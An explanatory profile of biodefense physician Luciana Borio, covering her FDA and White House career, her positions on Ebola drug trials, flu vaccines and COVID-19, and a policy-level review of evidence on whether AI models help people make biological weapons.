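# Luciana Borio on AI, biotechnology and biosecurity risk

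## Who is Luciana Borio?

Luciana Borio is a Brazilian-American physician who specializes in infectious diseases and in biodefense, the work of preventing, detecting and responding to biological attacks and dangerous outbreaks. She was acting chief scientist of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, and then spent nearly two years as director for medical and biodefense preparedness at the White House National Security Council (NSC). She is now a venture partner at ARCH Venture Partners, which invests in biotechnology, and a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign policy think tank. She also sits on the board of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers.

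AI matters to Borio's field because software that helps one laboratory design a vaccine might help someone else make a pathogen. She has worked in government on defenses against pathogens, and since 2021 she has worked at a firm that finances new biotechnology.

### Basic terms

Biosecurity, which is closely related to biodefense, means the measures that stop people from misusing dangerous organisms or the knowledge and tools to make them. A locked freezer in a virus laboratory is biosecurity, while a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine is biodefense. The vaccine is a medical countermeasure, meaning a vaccine, drug or diagnostic test for use against a biological, chemical or radiological threat. In *Meet MCMi*, the FDA uses a wider definition that includes detection devices and other equipment.

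Dual-use research is done for a good purpose but has results that could also cause harm. In the standard example, from 2011, two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The scientists wanted to know whether the virus might evolve to cause a human pandemic, but critics feared that the published results would help someone start a pandemic deliberately.

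A large language model is an AI system, trained mainly on text, that answers questions and carries out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and a biology student can ask either why an experiment failed. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, that predicts or proposes new ones. AlphaFold uses the sequence of a protein's building blocks to predict the shape the protein will fold into. RFdiffusion proposes proteins that do not exist in nature, such as one that would stick to a chosen part of a virus. The two kinds of system are now somewhat less distinct, since a language model can run a design tool for its user.

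Uplift is the help a person gets from an AI system beyond what the internet and other existing sources already give. A chatbot that repeats a textbook, for example, adds little for someone who owns the textbook. Researchers can measure uplift by giving two groups the same task and letting one use only the internet and the other use the AI system as well.

A digital design still has to be made into a physical molecule, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. In synthesis screening, makers of custom DNA and RNA check each order and the customer placing it. A company might compare the order with the genomes of known pathogens and, if it finds a match, ask for proof that the buyer does legitimate work.

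### Training and early work on bioterrorism

Luciana Borio was born in Rio de Janeiro, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Luciana Borio* (2020). She earned her medical degree at George Washington University in 1996 and finished a residency in internal medicine in New York in 1999, according to the FDA's *Meet Luciana Borio, M.D., Assistant Commissioner for Counterterrorism Policy*. She then did a combined fellowship in infectious diseases at Johns Hopkins University and critical care at the National Institutes of Health. She has practiced medicine part-time at Johns Hopkins through most of her later jobs.

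Her first notable paper came out seven weeks after someone mailed a letter containing anthrax to a US Senate office in October 2001. *Death Due to Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax* (Borio, Frank and colleagues, 2001) describes two postal workers from the facility that processed the letter, both of whom died despite antibiotics. Doctors mistook one man's illness for an ordinary viral infection and sent him home. Five days into the illness, he went to an emergency room struggling to breathe, and by then the staff knew of other anthrax cases and suspected he had it too. The other man's doctors made a working diagnosis of anthrax because they had seen news reports about sick postal workers.

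Borio and colleagues concluded that clinicians need fast information about an outbreak to consider inhalational anthrax, because its early symptoms look like those of many common illnesses. They also called for rapid tests that could tell common infections from agents of bioterrorism. The two cases show how a competent hospital could miss the disease, though they are too few to show how often doctors would.

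A little over five months later she was first author of a much broader paper in the same journal, *JAMA*. In *Hemorrhagic fever viruses as biological weapons* (2002), Borio, Inglesby and colleagues asked what doctors and health officials should do if an attacker used Ebola, Marburg, Lassa or a related virus against civilians. The 26 members of the Working Group on Civilian Biodefense came from medical centers, public health, the military and other government agencies. They reviewed the literature back to 1966 and wrote three formal drafts, the last of which they all approved. The paper is a consensus statement, so its recommendations rest on expert judgment about limited evidence.

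The group expected the first feverish patients to appear between 2 and 21 days after an attack, and expected doctors to be slow to recognize diseases that most had never seen. Hospital laboratories could not identify the viruses quickly and would have to send samples to one of two federal laboratories. The antiviral drug ribavirin might help against some of the viruses but not against Ebola or Marburg, and only yellow fever had a licensed vaccine, which was in short supply. CIDRAP News reported in *Healthcare system not ready for attack with hemorrhagic fever viruses* (2002) that the group recommended strict infection control, a larger national supply of ribavirin, and research on vaccines, drugs and rapid tests.

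One objection was that terrorists would avoid a weapon they had no protection against. The group responded that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to obtain Ebola virus. Borio told Scientific American, in *Scientists Assess Potential Ramifications of Biological Attack with Hemorrhagic Fever Viruses*, that nobody could predict whether anyone would use these viruses, but that weaponizing them was possible and "we in medicine and public health are obliged to prepare." Her argument doesn't rely on an estimate of how likely an attack is, and it doesn't establish how much preparation is enough.

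Borio was then at the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies. From 2003 to 2008 she was a senior associate at the Center for Biosecurity of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, which members of the Hopkins group had set up. It had no official authority, and its staff worked through research and advice. The center is now part of Johns Hopkins, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

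At the same time, she advised the US Department of Health and Human Services on biodefense programs from 2001 to 2008. She managed projects that used mathematical models to estimate how a biological attack would affect civilians' health. For example, a model might start from an assumed anthrax release and calculate how many people would fall ill, how soon they would need antibiotics, and therefore how many doses to stockpile. The department used the results to help decide which countermeasures to buy. She influenced those purchases indirectly, since the officials she advised made the decisions.

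### The FDA

Borio joined the FDA in 2008, according to the agency's biography of her, as a medical reviewer in its Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which handles vaccines and blood products. (The *Proxy Statement* (2026) of Insulet, a medical device maker on whose board she sits, gives 2009 as the start of her FDA service.) By 2010 she was assistant commissioner for counterterrorism policy, and she also directed the agency's Office of Counterterrorism and Emerging Threats.

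This post probably gave her the most practical power. In *Luciana Borio, MD Food and Drug Administration*, PDA, an association for drug manufacturing professionals, describes her as the FDA's point of entry for policy on counterterrorism and emerging threats. With other agencies, she helped decide which countermeasures the country needed, coordinated the research to evaluate them, and planned how they would reach patients in an emergency. She also led the Medical Countermeasures Initiative, the FDA's program to get such products developed and ready for use. The agency's product centers decided whether to approve a particular vaccine or drug, so her role was to set priorities and remove obstacles to a decision.

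In March 2015 the FDA named Borio acting chief scientist, effective at the end of the month. She replaced Stephen Ostroff, who was leaving to become acting commissioner, and a deputy took over the daily running of her counterterrorism office, according to BioCentury's *FDA appoints Borio acting chief scientist* (2015). As acting deputy chief scientist, she had already overseen work that spanned the agency's divisions, such as scientific integrity and better methods for evaluating medical products. She worked at the FDA during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika emergencies.

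### The White House and a doubtful claim about Ebola

In 2017 the FDA lent Borio to the National Security Council, which advises the president on security and coordinates the agencies involved. Denise Hinton replaced her as acting chief scientist, as Pink Sheet reported in *Chief Scientist At US FDA Is Hinton*. Most biographies date her time at the White House only as 2017 to 2019, but her professional profile on The Org, *Luciana Borio*, lists July 2017 through March 2019.

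An NSC director brings agencies together and drafts policy for the president, but the departments control the money and staff. Borio worked on antibiotic resistance and on an executive order to modernize the country's influenza vaccines. President Trump signed the order in September 2019, after she had left. Carnegie Corporation of New York also lists her as a member of the NSC's pandemic response team until 2018.

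CFR, in *Luciana L. Borio*, incorrectly states that she coordinated the response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa while at the NSC. She joined the NSC in 2017, and Mire and Marzi (2022), in *Hemorrhagic Fever Viruses*, date the epidemic to 2013–2016. She worked on the epidemic while at the FDA, according to both Carnegie and Insulet.

The claim still appears in several profiles. NTI's *Luciana Borio, M.D.* includes it, and the speakers' agency Leigh Bureau, in a profile with the same title, credits her with Ebola work at both the FDA and the NSC. ARCH Venture Partners included the claim when announcing her appointment, but the firm's current profile, *Luciana Borio, M.D.*, leaves it out. The error may come from confusing two regions, since two Ebola outbreaks began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in Central Africa, in 2018, when she was at the NSC. *Luciana Borio, MD*, from the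 biotechnology trade association BIO, mentions Ebola work at the NSC without naming a region, which would fit this explanation, but this is a guess. Her work on the West African epidemic took place while she was at the FDA.

### Investment and policy work since 2019

After leaving the White House, she became a vice president at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm that finds and backs technologies for US intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel is legally independent but works under a charter and an annual contract with the CIA. The Milken Institute's *Dr. Luciana Borio* lists her 2019 title as vice president for technical staff, which suggests that she evaluated technologies and did not run the fund. CFR says she stayed until 2021, while Insulet and The Org say she left in 2020.

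Borio's CFR fellowship began in September 2020, according to The Org. It gives her a place to publish and a hearing among officials, though no authority over policy. From November 2020 to January 2021 she served on the COVID-19 advisory board of President-elect Biden's transition team. Biden's team also vetted her to lead the FDA, according to Endpoints News' *Bob Nelsen's ARCH adds FDA, biodefense expertise with appointment of Luciana Borio*, but someone else got the job. ARCH hired her in July 2021, and the National Academy of Medicine elected her a member the same year.

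At ARCH she helps find, evaluate and develop investments. Robert Nelsen, one of the firm's founders, told Endpoints News that she would work on projects in manufacturing, clinical trials, gene editing and cell therapy, among other areas.

### Current affiliations and interests

CFR publishes the fullest list of her outside roles. Besides her positions at ARCH, NTI and Johns Hopkins, it lists her as a board member of Eagle Pharmaceuticals and of Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, as a trustee of Noblis, a nonprofit contractor to federal agencies, and as a consultant to the bank Goldman Sachs. Insulet's shareholders re-elected her to another three-year term in May 2026. Her Insulet role seems unlikely to affect her views on AI and pathogens, but three other roles are more relevant to the subject.

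ARCH Venture Partners has invested in AI drug discovery through Xaira Therapeutics, which it incubated with Foresite Labs and which opened in 2024 with more than $1 billion. Xaira's founders include David Baker, whose laboratory at the University of Washington created RFdiffusion. Strict rules on biological design tools could raise costs for companies like Xaira, and government orders for countermeasures could help other companies that ARCH backs. ARCH's description of Borio's work there covers manufacturing, clinical development and new treatments, but doesn't mention AI or Xaira.

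NTI has an interest in more control because it campaigns for stronger biosecurity, including synthesis screening, and depends on donors who share that concern. A board member helps oversee such an organization but does not write its reports, so an NTI position counts as Borio's only if she has stated or signed it.

She also sits on the scientific advisory board of CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. That role gives her a reason to favor spending on vaccines, but she and her coauthors had already called for new vaccines in 2002, nearly fifteen years before CEPI existed.

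## What did she do and advise in earlier epidemics?

### Ebola and the argument over randomized trials

When Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014, doctors had no proven treatment. Several experimental drugs had protected animals or acted against the virus in cell cultures. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it ethical to offer such drugs to patients, but researchers disagreed about how to test them. Borio, then an assistant commissioner at the FDA, wanted randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug and who gets only the usual care. In November, with the death toll near 5,000, the Los Angeles Times (2014) quoted her as saying, "We have an obligation to provide a lot more than hope."

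A month later, she set out the argument with two FDA colleagues in *Evaluating Ebola Therapies* (Cox, Borio and Temple, 2014). Some doctors wanted to give the drugs to as many patients as supplies allowed and compare the death rate with that of past outbreaks. Borio and her colleagues objected that past outbreaks had killed anywhere from less than half to more than 80% of patients. If 50 of 100 treated patients died, the drug would seem to have saved 30 people when compared with an outbreak that killed 80%, but to have killed five when compared with one that killed 45%. Better nursing could also improve survival even if the drug did nothing.

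They feared that doctors might adopt a useless or harmful drug, or abandon one that saved a modest number of lives. Developers had also skipped much of the usual early testing, and without a control group doctors might not be able to tell a drug's side effects from the symptoms of Ebola.

Seventeen researchers had already made the opposing case in *The Lancet*, in *Randomised controlled trials for Ebola* (Adebamowo, Bah-Sow and colleagues, 2014). They started from equipoise, the principle that a doctor may assign treatment by chance only when unsure which option is better for the patient. They argued that this principle breaks down when usual care does little and as many as 70% of patients die. Nobody had asked the Western medical workers who received experimental drugs to accept random assignment, and the seventeen researchers wrote that they would not have accepted it themselves.

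They also argued, on practical grounds, that frightened people who distrusted the authorities after civil wars could not be expected to give informed consent to such a trial, and that insisting on one might drive patients away from the treatment centers that were containing the epidemic. They proposed instead to try different drugs at different sites, drop the failures quickly and save randomized trials for drugs that looked promising but uncertain. Médecins Sans Frontières and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, were planning trials without randomization, according to BioCentury's *Adapting to circumstance* (2014).

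Borio and her coauthors answered the ethical objection mainly by pointing out that some drugs were too scarce to treat everyone. Most patients would go without them whatever the trial design, so a lottery was a fair way to share the supply. They also wanted investigators to adapt the trial as it ran by checking results repeatedly, testing several drugs against one control group, and giving any drug that worked to everyone from then on.

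The scarcity argument is strong for a drug like ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies that existed in only a few hundred treatment courses. It doesn't work for favipiravir, an influenza drug whose maker had enough tablets for about 10,000 patients. There, the case for a control group rests on the possibility that the drug was useless or harmful, but someone facing a 70% chance of death might still reasonably want to take that risk. Much therefore depended on how well patients would do with good ordinary care. Adebamowo and colleagues thought such care made little difference, while Borio's group thought it probably improved survival.

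### What the ZMapp trial showed

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sponsored the randomized trial of ZMapp that Borio had argued for. The drug had earlier saved all 18 monkeys in an experiment, even when researchers waited until five days after infection to treat them. The human trial began enrolling patients in March 2015, when the epidemic was already fading, and stopped in November with 72 of the planned 200 patients.

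*A Randomized, Controlled Trial of ZMapp for Ebola Virus Infection* reported that 13 of the 35 patients who received standard care alone died (37%), compared with 8 of the 36 who also received ZMapp (22%). The investigators estimated a 91.2% probability that ZMapp helped, below the 97.5% they had set in advance as the standard of proof. On a conventional analysis, the results were compatible with anything from 36 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 7 more.

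AFP (2016) reported that seven of the eight deaths in the ZMapp group came before the second of three planned infusions. A WHO official took this as a sign that the drug worked best when given early. That may be right, but patients with more virus in their blood also died more often, so those who died early may just have been the sickest.

The control group's result is the best evidence for Borio's side. If investigators had compared the ZMapp patients with the 70% death rate that Adebamowo and colleagues cited, the drug would have seemed to prevent about two-thirds of deaths. But care without ZMapp would also have seemed to prevent nearly half. Adebamowo and colleagues did propose measuring death rates under standard care again, which would have reduced this error. Even then, patients at different times and places could still have differed in how sick they were.

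The Ebola trials without randomization produced inconclusive results, according to *Integrating Clinical Research into Epidemic Response* (2017), a review by a National Academies expert committee. The favipiravir trial enrolled 126 patients and could not establish whether the drug worked, yet Guinea made favipiravir part of standard treatment. Investigators who gave 84 patients plasma from Ebola survivors saw no significant improvement, but they could have missed a moderate one.

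Another team stopped its trial of the drug TKM-130803 after 11 of 14 patients died. The team had used a staged design that begins without a control group and moves to a randomized trial if the results are promising. *Evaluating Clinical Trial Designs for Investigational Treatments* (2015) had defended such a design as a quick way to discard ineffective drugs, but acknowledged that changes in care, the virus or the mix of patients could distort the results. The TKM investigators could not tell whether their patients had been sicker than earlier ones.

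The National Academies committee concluded that researchers should have used randomization more widely. Patients in all three West African countries joined the ZMapp trial, so the practical objection had been too pessimistic. The committee, however, gave much of the credit for this enrollment to changing conditions and the team's work with local communities. The ethical objection is harder to settle this way, because patients' willingness to join does not show that doctors were right to withhold a drug. Borio's group had also called randomized trials the fastest way to get an answer, but the ZMapp trial ended without a firm one.

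A later trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo randomly assigned patients to one of four experimental treatments, with ZMapp as the comparison, so every patient was assigned a drug. Mulangu (2019) reported in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Ebola Virus Disease Therapeutics* that two other antibody treatments, MAb114 and REGN-EB3, reduced deaths more than ZMapp did. Adebamowo and colleagues had suggested randomizing patients between experimental drugs, and Borio's group had wanted each successful drug to become the comparison for the next. The Congo trial came close to both ideas, although ZMapp had never been conclusively shown to work.

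### Influenza at the National Security Council

In May 2018 Borio spoke at a symposium marking the centenary of the 1918 influenza pandemic. She called flu "our number one health security issue," according to KFF's *Trump Administration Views Influenza As Priority Health Security Issue*. She also said the government could not yet respond "with the speed that we need to," as quoted in Axios' *Pandemic flu is #1 health security concern* (2018).

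Her main complaint was about vaccine production. Manufacturers made 85% of seasonal flu vaccine in chicken eggs, a process that took six months and that she called "the state of technology, for the 1950s." A pandemic can spread around the world faster than that. The other 15% came from newer methods, which were faster but cost more. She also criticized China for not sharing flu virus samples through the WHO, as it had agreed to do. Vaccine makers need recent samples to match a vaccine to the virus.

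The executive order she worked on addressed the first of these problems by setting up a federal task force to reduce the country's reliance on eggs and speed up vaccine production. President Trump signed it a few months before COVID-19 appeared, but the COVID-19 vaccines did not depend on eggs, so the pandemic was a poor test of the policy. She also said the administration was focusing on a universal flu vaccine, which would protect against many strains. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, told Axios that some version should be ready in four to five years, but none reached the market within that time.

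The week she gave her warning, the head of the NSC's global health security office left, and John Bolton, the national security adviser, merged the office with one that dealt with weapons of mass destruction. After COVID-19 arrived, Beth Cameron, who had run the office under President Obama, argued that the merger had cost the White House the team whose job was to spot a pandemic early and press the departments to act. Tim Morrison, who led the merged office, responded that experts had gone on working on biodefense and that the change had removed duplication. Borio stayed until 2019, which gives Morrison some support but doesn't refute Cameron's argument, because specialists can keep their jobs and still lose influence when no senior official works on pandemics full-time.

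### COVID-19

In late January 2020, when the United States had only a handful of known COVID-19 cases, Borio wrote *Act Now to Prevent an American Epidemic* for the *Wall Street Journal* with Scott Gottlieb, who had led the FDA until the previous year. They predicted more American cases but thought there was still time to avoid the worst. Their proposals included quarantines and flu vaccination, which doesn't stop a coronavirus but would presumably reduce the number of patients with similar symptoms.

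They expected school closures and border screening to buy time at most. Some infected travelers would have no symptoms, others would seem to have an ordinary respiratory illness, and airport staff had no rapid test to tell them apart. They were right about this. The epidemic they hoped to prevent still happened, but that does not show whether faster action would have worked.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *COVID-19* (2020) records a fuller assessment she gave senators on February 12, when the country had 13 known cases. Borio told the committee to expect "a lot more cases in the United States in the near future" and said the virus was deadly enough to severely strain hospitals. Other witnesses shared her concern, and Asha George of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense advised the government to plan for hundreds of thousands of cases.

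Borio named diagnostic tests, hospitals and supplies of essential medicines and equipment as the main weaknesses. When Senator Tom Carper asked each witness for the most important thing, she chose hospitals, which she said could not "afford to lose a minute." New York's hospitals were overwhelmed within two months, and staff around the country ran short of masks and gowns.

She was less perceptive about the federal agencies. She told the senators that coordination among them was "stronger than ever" and praised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for developing a test quickly. But many state laboratories could not get the CDC's first kits to work properly. The Federation of American Scientists' *US running out of time to brace its public health infrastructure* described a CDC plan to test patients with flu-like symptoms in five cities, and the faulty kits delayed the plan.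 At the committee's next hearing, on March 5, its chairman, Ron Johnson, said tests were still so scarce that patients had to meet strict criteria to get one.

Part of the trouble lay in a procedure that Borio had once overseen, the emergency use authorization, which lets the FDA allow an unapproved test, drug or vaccine during a crisis. Gottlieb warned the senators that once the agency had authorized the CDC's test, other laboratories needed the FDA's permission to use their own. Borio said that the FDA reviewed such requests quickly and that some checking was essential, because inaccurate tests seemed to be causing problems in China. The CDC's faulty kits showed why accuracy mattered, but they also left the country with few alternatives. Gottlieb's warning was more useful that month than Borio's defense of the reviews, and on February 29 the FDA let qualified laboratories start using their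 own tests before it had authorized them.

Her optimism about vaccines proved more accurate. She said that in past epidemics researchers had mostly produced countermeasures in time for the next outbreak, but that science had advanced enough to aim to have them ready for the current one. The FDA authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines ten months later.

### Advice she has repeated

Borio has asked for rapid tests since her first papers on bioterrorism, when hospitals depended on federal laboratories to identify hemorrhagic fever viruses. In early 2020 hospitals were again sending samples to a federal laboratory, this time to test for COVID-19. She told the senators that doctors needed a test they could run where they saw patients, and that the technology already existed but had been hard to bring to market.

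She has also insisted on ordinary medical care. In the Ebola debate, her side assumed that fluids and good nursing save lives, and in 2020 she called drugs "an incremental benefit" on top of that care. She estimated that the federal government was spending roughly $250 million a year on hospital preparedness, which paid for plans but not for the capacity to carry them out. She wanted more money with firmer expectations attached, specialized hospitals for the most complex cases, and telemedicine to connect those hospitals with rural clinics.

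In 2018 she said that "we do not close borders to control flu," and her article with Gottlieb made a similar point about the coronavirus. Both times she put more weight on domestic measures, such as making vaccines faster or finding and treating the sick.

Borio called for reliable evidence in her advice on both Ebola drugs and COVID-19 tests. A National Academies workshop summary lists her among the speakers who held that a study is unethical unless its results will be interpretable. She allowed more flexibility for vaccines. One example from the workshop was an Ebola trial in which some contacts of patients got the vaccine at once and others got it 21 days later, which gave researchers a control group while still offering everyone the vaccine.

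## What has she said about AI and biological weapons, and what does the evidence show?

### Her own statements

Borio has said little on the public record about AI and biological weapons. Her most relevant remarks, in The Interconnect's podcast episode *Unlocking Biotech's Potential* (March 27, 2025), concern the risks of biotechnology in general. She said more in that episode about what AI can do for medicine.

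The other guest was Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, Endy called some AI models trained on biological sequences exciting and others scary. His example was a model of marine snail toxins, which might lead to new medicines but are also very dangerous and have no antitoxin. The host, Martin Giles, promised to return to this double use, then asked Borio about pandemics. When he returned to it, he asked her for principles to guard against the risks of biotechnology as a whole, so she never addressed Endy's example.

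She answered that the risks were real and that the first principle was to understand them, but she spent most of her answer warning against overregulation. She said guardrails are for people trying to do good science, while for those "intent in doing us harm, these guardrails are simply speed bumps." She wanted biologists to build a culture of responsibility and avoid "silly experiments," and wanted resilient systems for responding when something goes wrong. She thought people could easily give risk too much weight when new medicines might relieve so much suffering, but added that others might feel very differently.

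Her point about speed bumps is strongest for a government weapons program, which has its own laboratories and scientists and can ignore another country's rules. It is weaker for an amateur who depends on a commercial chatbot and a mail-order DNA company, because a speed bump may be enough to stop them. If AI is making amateurs much more dangerous, guardrails are worth more than she allowed. She didn't discuss this possibility, and it would be a mistake to read her answer as a considered view on AI.

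She was enthusiastic about AI in medicine. She said it was "influencing everything," from drug discovery to clinical trials and monitoring medicines after approval, and she expected it to give patients accurate information suited to their case. She also thought AI could explain a vaccine's risks and benefits to people, who are bad at judging risk. The biological threat she named was a natural one, influenza. She chose it when asked to bet on the next pandemic, because H5 bird flu viruses were spreading more widely.

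The Council on Foreign Relations doesn't list AI among Borio's specialties, and her speakers' agency, Leigh Bureau, promotes her articles and interviews about COVID-19 and bird flu.

She also did not sign the best-known joint statement on the subject from NTI's circle, the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025). Several people close to her work did, including her 2002 coauthor Tom Inglesby, the former White House official Beth Cameron and two of NTI's own staff. NTI's web version lists slightly more names, but not Borio's. A missing signature is weak evidence, since the organizers may not have asked her, or she may have agreed with the text and had other reasons not to sign.

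Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) report on an NTI exercise about AI and biology in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*. They state that their views do not necessarily reflect those of NTI's board, which includes Borio. CFR takes no institutional positions on policy.

### How AI might lower the barriers

The signatories of the 2025 statement said AI would probably make it easier for malicious people to get the knowledge and troubleshooting help they need, so that more of them could cause harm. They also said AI could increase the maximum harm by helping someone design a pathogen worse than any found in nature. They thought this might be feasible within a few years unless developers and governments put guardrails in place.

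An attacker would have to find out which organisms or toxins are dangerous, make a plan, settle on a design, do the laboratory work, and produce and release enough of the result. An attacker who uses a known natural pathogen can skip the design step. Failure at any needed step ends the attempt, so help with the early steps matters most to someone who could already manage the later ones.

NTI's *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, published in 2023, connects each claim to one kind of model. Many of the experts NTI consulted believed that large language models could increase the number of people able to do harm by explaining technical information to non-experts. These explanations would help with knowledge and planning, and perhaps with laboratory work if a model can suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design tools mainly affect the design step. They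 have fewer users, who usually have scientific training, but some of the experts thought these tools were more likely than language models to produce something worse than anything found in nature.

The two risks overlap now that language models can run design tools, as some of NTI's experts had expected. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel mentions another worry, that automated laboratories that accept orders over the internet might one day let someone produce a weapon remotely. Borio did not say in the podcast which kind of model worried her more.

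### Knowledge and planning

In an early academic exercise that alarmed many people, a chatbot helped graduate students identify four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and gave them instructions in lay terms, all within an hour. Helena, an organization that runs projects on global problems, describes the exercise in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*. It acknowledged that the instructions would not enable an untrained person to make such a pathogen, and that the students might have got the same results without AI, given more time and training. The exercise had no second group of students using only the internet, so it could not show how much the chatbot had added.

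The think tank RAND made that comparison in a study published in January 2024. Small teams playing attackers spent several weeks planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a language model. Experts then scored how workable the plans were, and RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

RAND's result was reassuring about the models of 2023, and people still cite it, but it is now mostly of historical interest. The study had too few teams to detect a modest effect. Its models were also far weaker than those of 2026, which can work on a problem for hours and use other software. The teams only wrote plans, so the study didn't test whether anyone could carry one out.

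### Design

When NTI consulted its experts in 2023, the best design tools worked on single proteins. Users considered such a tool successful if 20 to 50% of its proposals worked as intended, and they had to test the proposals in a laboratory to find out which ones did. Biology also gets much harder to predict as systems get larger. A tool can estimate fairly well how a mutation in one protein will change how it binds to one other molecule. Predicting what the same mutation will do inside a cell is far harder, and predicting whether a virus will spread through a genetically diverse population is harder still. For this reason, some of the experts worried more about toxins and simple changes to existing organisms than about entirely new pathogens.

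The National Academies reached a similar view in a March 2025 report for the Department of Defense. According to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, the committee considered whether AI could design biological molecules such as toxins, make known pathogens more harmful, or design new viruses from scratch. It concluded that existing tools could design such molecules but not a new virus, partly because nobody had the data to train a model to do so. A committee member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project's *The Real Risks, and Real Promise, of AI in Biotech* that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people claimed.

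Six months later, part of that conclusion was out of date. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute in California used Evo, a genome model Endy had mentioned in the podcast with Borio, to propose complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Of the roughly 300 designs they built and tested, 16 produced working viruses. As recently as July, the AIxBio statement had described whole viral genomes as something future models might design.

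This is still far from designing a human pathogen. The virus is one of the smallest and best studied, it can't infect people, and Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. The team also had the skill to build the designs and identify the ones that failed. But the experiment weakens any argument that AI cannot design a working virus, and an assessment of design tools from early 2025 needs checking against later developments.

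### The laboratory-skill objection

The most common reason for doubting that chatbots will enable attacks is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill learned through practice and hard to write down. For example, an experienced technician can notice that a culture looks wrong before any measurement confirms it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, the guest in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, has long argued that governments and terrorist groups struggle with such skills and with organizing the work. Many of the laboratory scientists NTI consulted agreed that an attacker would need significant resources, infrastructure and several kinds of expertise.

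Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that Borio and her coauthors cited in 2002, supports this objection. The cult had money, laboratories and members with scientific degrees, and its biological weapons failed anyway. But the case could also count against the objection if the cult failed partly through mistakes that a competent adviser would have caught, because a good language model might now provide that advice.

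The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, addresses this possibility with 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments, the kind a scientist would normally take to a more experienced colleague. Introducing an interview on AI and biological weapons, Wiblin (2026) reports that AI models scored 45%, while leading virologists scored 22% on questions in the areas they said they knew best. Wiblin concluded that the old reassurance about tacit knowledge "is crumbling."

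The scores show that models can put into words much of what people had assumed could not be written down. They are weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with the answers. The test gives the model an accurate description of a problem someone has already noticed, whereas a beginner may not realize that anything is wrong. A beginner also has to carry out the advice by hand, and cannot easily tell the correct answers from the many wrong ones. NTI's experts raised this last difficulty in 2023, when models invented facts more often than they do now.

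The research group Active Site tested this directly in a trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of biological tasks in a real laboratory over eight weeks, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference well within the range of chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It is the best evidence for the objection because it measured how people performed in a laboratory, but so few people in either group completed the core tasks that it could easily have missed a real effect on completing them all.

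Newer assessments are less reassuring. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), published in July after a public meeting on AI and biological threats, reports that controlled trials have found uplift for people with modest scientific backgrounds. This need not contradict Active Site's result. People can get much better at answering technical questions or planning experiments before they get better at carrying out the experiments, and someone with a little training may get more out of a model than someone with none. The models have also improved a lot since the summer of 2025.

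Developers have become more cautious too. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Wiblin describes Anthropic research in which biologists with doctorates did meaningfully better at weapons-relevant tasks with AI, and the benefit grew with each generation of models. Anthropic is assessing its own product, and a company might exaggerate a danger to advertise its model's capabilities. But it also has to pay for the safeguards and deal with customers' complaints when the safeguards block legitimate biology.

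People who disagree about AI in general signed the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who coauthored the book *AI Snake Oil*. They agree that AI now outperforms virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, but they call the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed." That seems right, because there is strong evidence that models know the relevant biology but only weak evidence that they can turn a complete beginner into a competent virologist.

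### Production, and who gains the most

None of these studies tested whether AI would help someone produce a pathogen in quantity and release it. NTI noted in 2023 that language models had already suggested hiring outside companies to do laboratory work, but it was unclear whether those companies would accept a malicious customer's order. Laboratory robots were then suited mostly to simple experiments and needed a lot of setup. Progress in automation could change this. Signatories of the 2025 statement observed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, were beginning to control laboratory equipment.

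Governments have had the money and expertise for these later steps for decades, so AI may change less for them. *Biosecurity 2026*, a bibliography by Graham, Keay and colleagues (2026) for a conference at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarizes Cross and Carus's argument that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead states to start new weapons programs. A government also has to want such a weapon and accept the risk that it will spread back home. US intelligence agencies wrote in their 2026 threat assessment, as quoted in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), that advances in fields such as genome editing "could lead to novel biological threats" or to accidental releases. CSIS is more definite in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, where it expects the barriers to bioterrorism to fall faster because of AI.

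People trained in biology may gain more from AI than either governments or amateurs. NTI's experts thought a language model could help someone trained in molecular biology move quickly into virology. Such a person already knows how to work in a laboratory, may have access to one, and is more likely than an amateur to spot a model's mistakes. Anthropic's results with trained biologists also suggest this.

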